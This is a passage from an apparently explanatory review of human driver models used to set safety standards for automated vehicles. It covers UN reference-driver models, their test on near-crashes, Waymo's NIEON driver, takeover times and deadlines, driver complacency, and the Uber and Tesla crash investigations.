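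The delays also stay the same however fast the other car moves sideways, although a real driver would probably notice a swerve sooner than a drift. Suppose both cars are 1.8 metres wide and start in the middle of lanes 3.5 metres wide. After leaving its wandering zone, the other car has to move another 1.3 metres before it is in the way. At a sideways speed of 1 metre per second this takes 1.3 seconds, and the modelled driver starts braking just before then, after 1.15 seconds. At 2 metres per second it takes less than 0.7 seconds, so the other car has been in the way for about half a second before the modelled driver starts braking.

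Another clause of the regulation sets a minimum for the machine itself. The system must avoid a car that cuts in at a steady, lower speed if the time to collision is more than

closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

when the intruding front wheel is 0.3 metres over the line, provided that the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. This describes a machine that brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. In the example, the formula gives 0.81 seconds, or a gap of 4.5 metres. If the other car is moving sideways at 1 metre per second, a gap that started at 10 metres has shrunk to about 5.7 by then. Here, at least, the clause demands more of the car than the fixed-delay model demands of a person.

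### A driver who brakes early

The regulation's other model is the fuzzy safety model, which Mattas and colleagues designed to represent a driver who anticipates trouble and brakes in proportion to it. In fuzzy logic, a situation can be partly unsafe, with a value between 0 and 1. The fuzzy driver can therefore brake gently, whereas the fixed-delay driver either does nothing or makes an emergency stop.

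The fuzzy model begins with a sideways check. The other car has to be ahead, slower and moving towards the automated car's lane, and it has to satisfy this condition:

sideways gap / sideways speed < (gap ahead + length of both cars) / closing speed + 0.1 s

The left side is the time until the other car arrives in front of the automated car. The right side is the time until the automated car has completely passed it, plus a small margin. If the other car would arrive first, the two might collide.

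The model then compares the gap ahead with two distances. Writing v for the automated car's speed and u for the other car's, they are:

safe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 4) − u²/(2 × 7) + 2

unsafe distance = 0.75v + v²/(2 × 6) − u²/(2 × 7)

Both formulas allow for the car ahead suddenly braking at 7 m/s². At the safe distance, the driver can react after 0.75 seconds, brake at a comfortable 4 m/s² and still stop 2 metres short. At the unsafe distance, even braking at 6 m/s² would barely prevent a collision. The model adds 2 metres to each threshold. In the example, it starts to brake when the gap is a little over 40 metres and reaches 4 m/s² at about 29. The model also runs a check that assumes the other car keeps its speed, and because of this it brakes harder at gaps below about 8 metres, up to 6 m/s².

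If the car cuts in 35 metres ahead, the fuzzy driver model brakes at about 2.2 m/s². The fixed-delay model, with more than six seconds to a collision, does nothing until the gap has shrunk to 11 metres and then brakes as hard as possible. Most people would prefer the fuzzy model's braking as passengers.

But the sideways check is very easy to satisfy. With the gap at 35 metres, cars 4.5 metres long and 1.7 metres between their sides, the other car satisfies it by drifting towards the automated car at only about 0.2 metres per second. At that speed it would take eight seconds to reach the automated car. Drivers often drift that slowly for a moment while staying in their lane, and the fuzzy driver would brake for them.

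### The models in 38 near-crashes

The regulation doesn't explain where the fixed-delay model's numbers come from. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, found only one earlier test of the two models, which the developers of the fuzzy model had run on ordinary motorway traffic filmed by a drone. Ordinary traffic is a poor test of a model used to decide which crashes people can avoid. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a survey from 2023, distinguishes a careful driver, who notices risk in time, from a competent driver, who handles the car well, and argues that critical situations are a better measure of competence than normal driving.

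Olleja and colleagues therefore turned to near-crashes. Their data came from an American study in which more than 3,000 volunteers drove cars fitted with cameras and radar. A search of its database produced 685 dangerous cut-ins, only three of which were crashes. From the first 209 usable near-crashes, the researchers and an earlier project selected 38. They left out drivers recorded as distracted. They also left out drivers who had steered to avoid the other car, because the UN models can only brake.

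For each event, the researchers reconstructed both cars' movements, mostly from the forward-facing video. They then removed the driver's braking, so that the car continued at a constant speed, and used each model to determine when it should brake. The other car repeated its recorded path regardless of the model's output. Simulators learned from traffic data are designed to avoid this simplification. Without any braking by the driver or a model, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

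| | Human drivers | Fixed-delay model | Fuzzy safety model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Events with braking | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Median start of braking, compared with the human driver | | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the other car was still entirely in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fixed-delay model braked later than the human driver in 27 of the 34 events. It crashed in three events where the human driver had avoided a crash, which is 13% of the events where braking determined whether there was a crash. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

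The drivers' perfect record is partly a result of selecting near-crashes, which by definition don't end in a crash. This probably matters little, since crashes made up less than half a per cent of the original 685 events. For the timing comparison, Olleja and colleagues took a deceleration of 0.2 m/s² as the start of a driver's response, but a driver can slow a car that much just by lifting off the accelerator. Some of the half-second difference may therefore come from drivers who had stopped accelerating but not yet braked. The three crashes are the more serious result, and they don't depend on this threshold in the same way.

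Olleja and colleagues think these drivers were average or somewhat worse. Two thirds were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed American drivers, and most were in the database because they had needed to brake or swerve sharply. If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should brake earlier than they did, but the fixed-delay model usually braked later.

By the same reasoning, some of the fuzzy model's early braking may be right. But in five events it braked more than two seconds before the human driver, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. In the earlier test on motorway traffic, it often braked for cars that never crossed the line.

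An overly cautious reference driver can make the standard unfair. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly towards the automated car's lane, stays in its own lane for a second or two, and then swerves across. The fuzzy driver avoids the crash because it has already slowed down in response to the drift. A good human driver rightly ignores the drift and may have no time to avoid the swerve. The model would then classify the crash as preventable, even though no sensible person could have prevented it. A manufacturer could satisfy the standard by building a car that brakes at every drift, but this would annoy its passengers and surprise the drivers behind.

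### Why no single reaction time works

Olleja and colleagues attribute the fixed-delay model's failures to a response that doesn't depend on how urgent the situation is. Choosing a different fixed delay would not solve this. With a shorter delay, the model would brake in time for the fast cut-ins, but it would also brake sooner than real drivers in slow ones.

In a 2000 review of braking studies, Marc Green identified the driver's expectation of having to brake as the most important influence on braking time. Drivers who knew that they would have to brake, and roughly when, responded about twice as fast as drivers who were taken by surprise. An average braking time from an experiment therefore depends partly on what the experimenter told the participants.

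The start of a reaction time is also hard to define. In a laboratory, the clock starts when a light comes on. In a cut-in, it could start when the other car begins to drift, when it reaches the line or when it crosses it, and each choice gives the same driver a different reaction time. In the fixed-delay model, the clock starts when the car is 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane. Yet most of the drivers in the near-crashes braked before the other car touched the line, so they were probably responding to something besides its position, such as its speed or angle.

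Markkula and colleagues found in 2016 that drivers in real rear-end emergencies responded sooner when the situation was more urgent. An evidence-accumulation model can explain this. In such a model, the driver continually adds up signs of danger and brakes when the total reaches a threshold, which happens sooner when the evidence is stronger.

A simplified version shows how one driver can have many reaction times. Let the evidence at each moment be one divided by the time to collision, which is approximately how fast the image of the car ahead is growing in proportion to its size. If the closing speed v is constant and the gap starts at D, the total after t seconds is:

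∫ v / (D − vt) dt = ln(D / remaining gap)

The total depends only on the proportion of the gap that has gone. Suppose a driver's threshold corresponds to losing 20% of it. At a closing speed of 5.6 metres per second, this driver responds after 0.36 seconds if the gap starts at 10 metres, and after 1.08 seconds if it starts at 30. The driver is equally alert in both cases and has the same threshold, but the reaction time triples. (A full model would add the time needed to move a foot to the brake, and random variation so that the same driver doesn't always respond at the same moment.)

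The crossover model works for new aircraft for a similar reason. A pilot's gain changes from one aircraft to another, but the rule for adjusting it stays the same. Likewise, a driver's threshold may stay the same even though reaction time changes from one conflict to another. Researchers have to measure whether the threshold does stay the same across different people and kinds of conflict.

The growing image of a car works well as evidence when the car is straight ahead. In a cut-in, the first sign is sideways movement, and its meaning depends on what the driver expects. A slight drift fits the expectation that the other car will stay in its lane, but a continued drift or a sudden swerve does not. Engström and colleagues at Waymo, the American driverless taxi operator, built this idea into a surprise-based model. As Olleja and colleagues describe it, a violation of the driver's expectations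 starts a change of belief, which leads to the response. The model measures response time from the moment the situation stops matching those expectations.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo uses this approach in a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". NIEON is never drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), Waymo's automated driving system has to compare well with NIEON at avoiding collisions to meet one of the company's criteria for acceptable safety.

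To set NIEON's response time, Waymo's researchers fitted a statistical distribution to human drivers whose eyes were on the road when a conflict arose. They found an approximately linear relation:

response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The ramp-up time is roughly how long the conflict takes to become obvious. It is short when a car swerves across the line and long when it drifts across, so NIEON responds faster to the swerve. The fixed-delay model uses the same delay for both, which is equivalent to a slope of zero.

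The intercept determines how strict the test is. Lowering it makes NIEON respond faster by the same amount in every conflict, which is similar to choosing a quicker driver from the population. Data on how human response times vary can't determine which driver the law should use as the standard. Waymo bases the choice on a minimum level of acceptable risk, and combines the results with those of other safety methods.

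Scanlon and colleagues, also at Waymo, tested NIEON and Waymo's driving system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes. NIEON avoided most of the crashes, and Waymo's system avoided more. The comparison with NIEON is more informative than one with the people in the original crashes, because some of those people may have been drunk or looking away. However, Waymo's employees developed the reference driver, chose how quickly it should respond and ran the comparison with their employer's own system. The result may still be right, but an outside test of NIEON on near-crashes, like the one Olleja and colleagues carried out on the UN models, would be more convincing.

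Later research has similar ties. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (2025) aims to explain drivers' collision avoidance with a single theory, in which people act to reduce the surprise they expect. Four of its authors worked for Waymo, which also funded Delft University of Technology for part of the research, and the paper discloses two patent applications that may cover its techniques. Few organisations other than makers of automated cars have large collections of recorded traffic conflicts, so regulators will probably have to rely on models from the companies they regulate or pay for independent ones.

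### The law in late 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The new regulation, Regulation 185, covers automated driving in general, whereas Regulation 157 covers only lane keeping systems. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, Regulation 185 will enter into force around the end of January 2027, about six months later than UN News (2026) expected.

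The new regulation requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Its co-chair explained in session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) that the draft relies less on strict test methods with pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring of the cars in service. The manufacturer therefore has more freedom to decide what a competent and careful driver would do.

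How much freedom manufacturers have depends partly on a guidance document that was still in draft during 2026. It was due to be restructured before a meeting in September (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). In May, Britain proposed that manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply the standard, and that they could use either a reference driver or a set of behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026).

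This flexibility avoids writing another set of doubtful constants into international law, but it can also make the models harder to check. Anyone can test the models in Regulation 157 because the regulation prints their equations and parameters, which is how Olleja and colleagues found the faults. If each manufacturer brings its own reference driver, approval authorities will have to check each one, and outside researchers may never see some of them.

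Britain is developing its own standard under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which aims for safety equal to or better than that of "careful and competent human drivers". The government's consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes a level of safety "equivalent" to that of these drivers. The consultation covered ten draft principles and closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go to Parliament in 2027.

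Britain's Law Commissions had earlier considered three possible standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and being safer overall than the average driver. Crash statistics can test the last of these without a driver model. The consultation paper cites Waymo's research, which found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel, but notes that the cars were in the United States and belonged to one operator. Such figures become available only after the cars have driven a very long way, and the average driver they represent includes drunk and distracted drivers. An authority that has to approve a new car against a higher standard before it goes on sale needs other evidence.

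The British government proposes to base its standard for automated vehicles on how a "careful and competent" driver behaves. When it asked what the phrase meant, it got no clear definition, but people readily described how such a driver acts. The draft principles draw on five themes from these answers: vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework used by driving examiners for automated cars. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane keeping systems, and defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

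Assessing a car against a list of behaviours covers much that a braking model leaves out. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise simulated tests for focusing on collision avoidance and propose a framework for judging driving as a whole. A car that never crashed would satisfy both UN models even if it blocked junctions and cut in on other vehicles.

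The consultation paper goes further and argues that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, automated cars as a group will be as safe as such drivers. This argument holds only if the assessment includes the rare moments when crashes happen. A driving examiner can judge in an hour whether a car keeps a sensible distance and gives way properly, but will hardly ever see another car swerve across the line 10 metres ahead. To judge how the automated car responds in that situation, the authority still needs to know how quickly a good driver would have braked.

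## Drivers who must take over from automation

The reference drivers in the last section are already driving, with their eyes on the road, when another car cuts in. In a car that steers and brakes by itself, the person behind the wheel must instead notice when the automation can't handle a situation, and then take over.

How closely the driver should watch the road depends on the system. On the scale from the engineering body SAE International, a Level 2 system steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals.

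A model of manual driving predicts how a driver will correct an error. A supervising driver sees the same error, but the automation is normally about to correct it, so the right response is usually to do nothing. Suppose a car at 100 km/h approaches a stationary queue, and the automation normally starts braking 6 seconds away. A manual driver who braked at that point would need only a gentle 2.3 m/s². A supervisor takes 1.5 seconds to be sure that the car won't brake and another second to reach the pedal, by which time the car needs to brake at 4 m/s². If the supervisor also spends 2 seconds looking at a phone, it needs more than 9 m/s², which is beyond most cars even on a dry road. A manual driving model fitted to the same person would predict the gentle braking.

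Few models cover drivers who must take over from automation. In *Computational Models of Human-Automated Vehicle Interaction*, the report of a 2022 seminar, Janssen, Baumann and colleagues observe that driver models mostly describe manual driving, while models of people in automated vehicles are mostly conceptual or qualitative. Designers have instead relied on one measurement, takeover time.

### What lengthens a takeover

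Takeover time runs from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, which many experimenters define as turning the steering wheel 2 degrees or moving the brake pedal 10% of its travel. Takeover quality is how well the driver then handles the situation, measured for example by how close the car comes to a collision or how violently it swerves. A fast takeover can still be a poor one, since a driver who wrenches the wheel after one second may crash.

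*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measurements. It combines 129 experiments with 4,556 participants, nearly all in driving simulators, and reports 520 average takeover times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Zhang and colleagues identified the factors that affected takeover time by comparing conditions within the same experiment.

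| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few experiments) | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Getting a request, compared with none | −0.58 s |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 s |

Drivers respond more slowly when they have more time, because they check the mirrors or adjust their seat first. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. Takeover time therefore depends on when drivers choose to take over as well as how quickly they can. This makes it hard to set a deadline from these data, because the measured times depend on the deadline the drivers were given. A model with a constant takeover time has the same flaw as the fixed-delay braking model.

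Drivers respond faster with practice, and most of the experiments tested each participant more than once, which suggests that the overall mean response time is too low for a driver's first real emergency. The averages also exclude participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that collisions depend on the slowest responses, and that their analysis can't show how much time is safe.

*Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied non-emergency takeovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway. In a simulator, 26 drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until it asked them to resume control. Those who were reading responded more slowly, and their response times varied more. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) gives the range of times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The University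 of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that the researchers advised designers to consider the whole range, not only the average.

Takeover times on real roads can be much shorter. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers. But these takeovers came from test programmes, where the drivers' job was to watch the car, so they are poor evidence of how quickly a commuter who is reading would take over.

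### An average that four drivers in ten would miss

An experiment by Li and colleagues, included in the review by Liang and colleagues, shows why a long tail of slow responses matters when drivers have a deadline. Younger drivers who were reading when they received a non-urgent request to take over responded in 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. Suppose their times follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Response times often have this shape, with most people near the fast end and a few very slow.

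| Deadline | Late, log-normal distribution | Late, ordinary bell curve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.61 s (the average) | 41% | 50% |
| 7 s | 5% | 3% |
| 10 s | 0.8% (1 in 125) | 0.02% (1 in 5,600) |

Both columns have the same mean and standard deviation. They nearly agree at 7 seconds, but at 10 seconds they differ by a factor of about 45. An experiment with 30 participants can't distinguish the two distributions, because it would probably include nobody that slow under either one. A manufacturer whose cars issue a million takeover requests a month would see 8,000 late responses under one distribution and fewer than 200 under the other.

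Researchers have often tested particular deadlines for taking over, most commonly 7 seconds. Liang and colleagues list eleven such studies, whose suggested deadlines range from 5 to 15 seconds. In eight of them, the suggested deadline was at least as long as the longest one tested. The recommendations seem to reflect the choice of test conditions as much as drivers' needs.

A very long deadline has drawbacks too, since drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long the current driver will need and add a buffer. From the published studies, they estimate an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. The approach makes sense when the car can detect that the driver is holding a phone. It is weaker for very slow drivers, because the prediction is fitted mostly to typical responses and few very slow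 ones, and the buffer comes from the same averages.

### Ten seconds in the UN regulation

UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request from an automated lane keeping system. If the driver hasn't taken over by then, the car may begin to stop, though after a severe failure it can begin at once. The regulation, as published on MarkLines, also requires any built-in screen the driver is using for something else to switch off as soon as the request starts.

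If the driver doesn't take over within the ten seconds, the car stops on the motorway, which is dangerous but much less so than a moving car that nobody is controlling. The rule also requires the automation to keep driving safely during the wait. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres in that time. The automation can't always detect a problem that far ahead, so it has to handle sudden events, such as another car cutting in, by itself.

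Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten (2024), in *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving*, tested take-over requests on a public ring road in Gothenburg. Thirty Volvo employees sat at the wheel of a car that appeared to drive itself, while a person in the back seat controlled it with a hidden steering wheel and pedals. Each employee received four requests. *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic* (2023), which appears to describe the same drives, reports that all the drivers switched the automation off within ten seconds.

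That is encouraging, but with no late responses in about 120 requests, the true rate could still be as high as 2.5%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. The uncertainty is larger than that suggests, because the 120 requests went to only 30 people. Some of the times in Eriksson and Stanton's study were well over ten seconds, but those drivers had no reason to hurry, so their times don't show that the regulation's limit is too short.

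A bigger concern is how little the Gothenburg drivers looked at the road after the request to take over. When the request came, 37% of them had their eyes on the road. One second later only 8% did, because the message appeared on the instrument display. They then had to press two buttons, and the display showed their progress. Their attention to the road didn't return to its normal level for manual driving until about 15 seconds after the request. A driver could satisfy the regulation at 5 seconds and be in sole charge of the car after barely looking at its surroundings. Ten seconds looks long enough for nearly everyone to take control, but too short to assume that they know what is around them.

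Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues found much more attentive behaviour in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* Eight Dutch assessors, who train driving examiners, thought aloud while supervising a simulated lane keeping system in real traffic jams. Although they knew they could look away, they generally kept watching, anticipated trouble and sometimes took over before the car asked. But they were experts on a short trip with a researcher beside them. In Gothenburg, where people could bring a magazine or a phone, drivers looked at the road 41% of the time during automation, compared with 75% when driving manually, and one looked away for about five minutes. A rule based on the assessors would describe how a licensing authority would like people to supervise.

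The question has become less pressing commercially because some manufacturers have paused their Level 3 systems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that these companies cite weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow conditions in which the systems work.

### After the driver takes over

At Level 2, the car often gives no takeover request, or gives one too late to use. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two test cars warned the driver only about half a second before leaving the lane. *Human-Autonomy Teaming and Takeover Performance in Automated Driving Systems*, a UC Davis report on a simulator experiment with 72 participants, puts the probability of a collision at 6% with timely warnings and as high as 52% without them.

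Wang and Zhou have the best data on takeovers in ordinary driving. They collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers, using equipment that recorded the road, the controls and the state of the automation. They excluded those in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, which left 6,206. In two thirds of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the automation switched off, usually by less than a tenth of a second.

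In 2,031 cases the car was still closing on the one in front when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than in the previous five. Some of this follows from arithmetic. With a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time to collision is 6 seconds, and it keeps falling until the car is braking at least 0.83 m/s² harder than the one ahead. The result means that the danger often peaks after the takeover time has ended, but not that the drivers made things worse. The median conflict took about two seconds to resolve, and about a quarter lasted longer than five. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* mentions drivers in earlier experiments who pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid a collision.

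Once people are driving again, a fairly simple model describes them well. Wang and Zhou fitted this equation to drivers' responses after 822 of the takeovers:

braking = 3.21 × (speed)^0.74 × (gap)^−0.22 × (closing speed / gap)

The last term, called looming, is one divided by the time to collision, as in the evidence-accumulation model. At 90 km/h, with the same gap and closing speed as before, the equation gives braking of 2.7 m/s² after a delay of about a third of a second. For drivers whose data were not used to fit it, the equation predicted the gap over five seconds with a typical error of 1.34 metres, provided that it was given the future motion of the car ahead.

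The equation generalises well to new people, but it applies only after the hard part of the takeover is over. Wang and Zhou also used it to help predict whether a driver was about to take over, by comparing the automation's approach with the approach the equation predicted for a human. Drivers did take over more often when the car closed in faster than a human would have, but adding this comparison raised the accuracy of the prediction only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

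### Automation that almost never fails

Drivers learn from experience how closely they need to watch the automation, and when it is reliable they learn to watch it very little. Suppose a system needs help once in 100 hours of driving, and its driver looks away a tenth of the time. On average, 1,000 hours will pass before the system needs help while the driver is looking away. Someone who drives for an hour a day would by then have nearly three years of evidence that looking away is harmless.

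In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), volunteers flew a simple flight simulation while an automated system monitored the engines. They noticed only about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, but about four fifths when its reliability alternated between good and poor. People who only had to monitor the engines noticed nearly all the failures, so the problem arises mainly when something else competes for attention, which in a car is often a phone.

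*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people through a four-week trial of Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. In the last two weeks, they were more likely to be distracted or to have both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. This behaviour had increased since the first two weeks in two of the three groups, and was common from the start in the third. A model fitted to the first week's data would have underestimated this behaviour in the fourth.

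Reducing automation failures may not reduce crashes in proportion, because drivers may miss a larger share of the failures that remain. If a system fails ten times over a given distance and its driver misses 5% of the failures, the expected number of missed failures is 0.5. It is still 0.5 if a new version fails only once over that distance but the driver misses half of the failures.

### The crash in Tempe

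On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A single operator sat behind the wheel to supervise the system. The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash includes a timeline from the car's records.

| Seconds before impact | What the car did | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
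| 5.6 | Radar detected her and classified her as a vehicle | 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Changed its classification several times between vehicle and unknown object | 45 mph |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle | 45 mph |
| 1.5 | Planned to steer around her | 44 mph |
| 1.2 | Found that steering would not work and recognised an emergency, then waited | 43 mph |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down | 40 mph |
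| 0.02 | The operator took the steering wheel | 39 mph |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would walk into the vehicle's path.

Uber's engineers built in the one-second wait because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system checked the danger and the operator had a chance to act. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the wait, the car only slowed gradually and sounded the alert. Uber had also turned off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

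The delay was only part of the problem. When it began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and needed 26 metres to stop at 7 m/s². Braking that hard at once would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to roughly 17 mph, or somewhat more than 17 because real brakes take time to build up force. To stop before hitting her, the driver or the automation would have had to brake a little earlier.

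The operator was supposed to take over from the automation but was looking down while a television programme streamed on the operator's phone. A camera in the car showed that the operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the fatal 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, and named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. Uber had recently gone from two people in each car to one, and managers rarely checked the recordings from the camera that faced the operator.

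The design modelled the operator only as someone who is always watching. If that were true, waiting a second before braking would be reasonable, because the operator would already have reacted. But Uber gave one person the long, monotonous task of supervising automation that usually worked, and people stop watching in those conditions. The company later removed the delay, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators in real time.

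### Tesla and the driver it relies on

Tesla's Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, so Tesla's customers must supervise the automation as Uber's operator did, but without the operator's training. For years the cars checked drivers' attention mainly by measuring torque on the steering wheel, which a resting hand produces whether or not the driver is looking at the road. In 2021 Tesla also began using the camera inside the car.

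Five days after the Tempe crash, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit a barrier at about 71 mph, killing its driver. The car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded in 2020 that the driver had probably been distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot, and that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers had contributed. The board had asked six manufacturers in 2017 to find better ways of sensing whether drivers are engaged, and by 2020 all but Tesla had replied.

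The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which has the power to force a recall, reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was in use or suspected of being in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. The agency linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse. It described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and considered its monitoring of drivers too weak for a system they could switch on in so many places.

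In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them software with more prominent alerts and a suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored them, though it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked. Crashes had continued, and drivers could opt out of part of the remedy.

Tesla says that its manuals and warnings make the driver responsible, and that its cars crash less often per mile with Autopilot on. The crash rates are hard to compare because people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer anyway. In August 2025, a Florida jury found Tesla one third responsible for a death in 2019, when a driver using Autopilot crashed while reaching for a dropped phone. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla blamed the driver, who had overridden the car's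 speed control by pressing the accelerator.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation of nearly 2.9 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, after reports that they had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the road. In December Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the latest version would let drivers text, depending on the surrounding traffic. The same month, California's motor vehicle department found the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" misleading. In February 2026 it dropped its threat to suspend Tesla's sales licence, after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing in California.

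In these disputes, Tesla and the regulators agree that drivers looked away. Tesla treats this as a breach of the instructions, whereas the regulators treat it as a predictable response to the product. The experiments on reliable automation support the regulators, since people monitor it less over time even when they know they should be watching.

### Simulating where attention goes

A cognitive architecture is a computer program that imitates the general limits of human thought, such as how long a mental step takes. Researchers add the knowledge needed for a particular task, and the program then performs it. *Modeling Driver Behavior in a Cognitive Architecture* (2006) describes Dario Salvucci's driver model, which runs in an architecture called ACT-R. The model's knowledge consists of if–then rules, which act one at a time and take about a twentieth of a second each.

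The simulated driver looks at a near point and a far point on the road, corrects the steering and speed, sometimes checks for other cars, and decides whether to change lanes. Then it starts again. The steering correction is:

change in wheel angle = a × change in far angle + b × change in near angle + c × near angle × time since last correction

This model steers in separate steps, unlike the continuous models used for pilots. If the simulated driver also has to dial a phone, the rules for dialling and driving alternate, so steering corrections come less often and the car wanders more. This effect does not require fitting a new parameter for distraction.

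Salvucci compared the model with people in a driving simulator. It reproduced their steering, their lane position and how they divided their gaze, both on curves and during lane changes. In related experiments, it also correctly predicted that dialling by hand would disturb steering more than dialling by voice. This is evidence that the model generalises to new tasks, but the drivers were steering throughout. To predict a takeover, the model would also need to represent how often a person checks on automation that seems to be working, and what they remember of the traffic when they look up.

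Sebok and Wickens addressed the first of these questions in *Implementing Lumberjacks and Black Swans Into Model-Based Tools to Support Human–Automation Interaction* (2017). The lumberjack refers to the idea that taller trees fall harder. Similarly, more automation improves performance in normal operation but makes it worse when the automation fails. Black swans are failures so rare that the operator doesn't expect them. They built both ideas into tools for designers, covering an aircraft's flight management system, a remotely controlled robot arm and the control of an environmental process.

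The first of the three tools ranked three flight management designs in the same order as experts did, which shows that it agrees with expert opinion but not that it predicts what pilots do. The robot arm test compared the complacency that the tool predicted with people's performance. The process control test compared predicted and measured times to find and repair faults under four kinds of automation. The last two tests were small but properly tested predictions against behaviour, and none of the three involved driving.

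Rare failures are also inherently difficult to test. A failure can truly surprise each participant only once, so each person supplies a single useful measurement, and a laboratory session of an hour or two can't reproduce months of trouble-free commuting. The models predict that drivers' responses to a failure will be slower and less certain when the automation is more reliable, but designers can't yet use them to estimate dependably how many drivers will be looking at the road when it fails.

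## Estimating an operator's trust in automation

Designers could have each car estimate how much its driver trusts the automation, instead of predicting how many drivers will be watching the road when the automation fails. The car could then warn an overconfident driver earlier, or show a doubtful one more of what its sensors detect. Control engineers who work on this treat trust as a hidden state.

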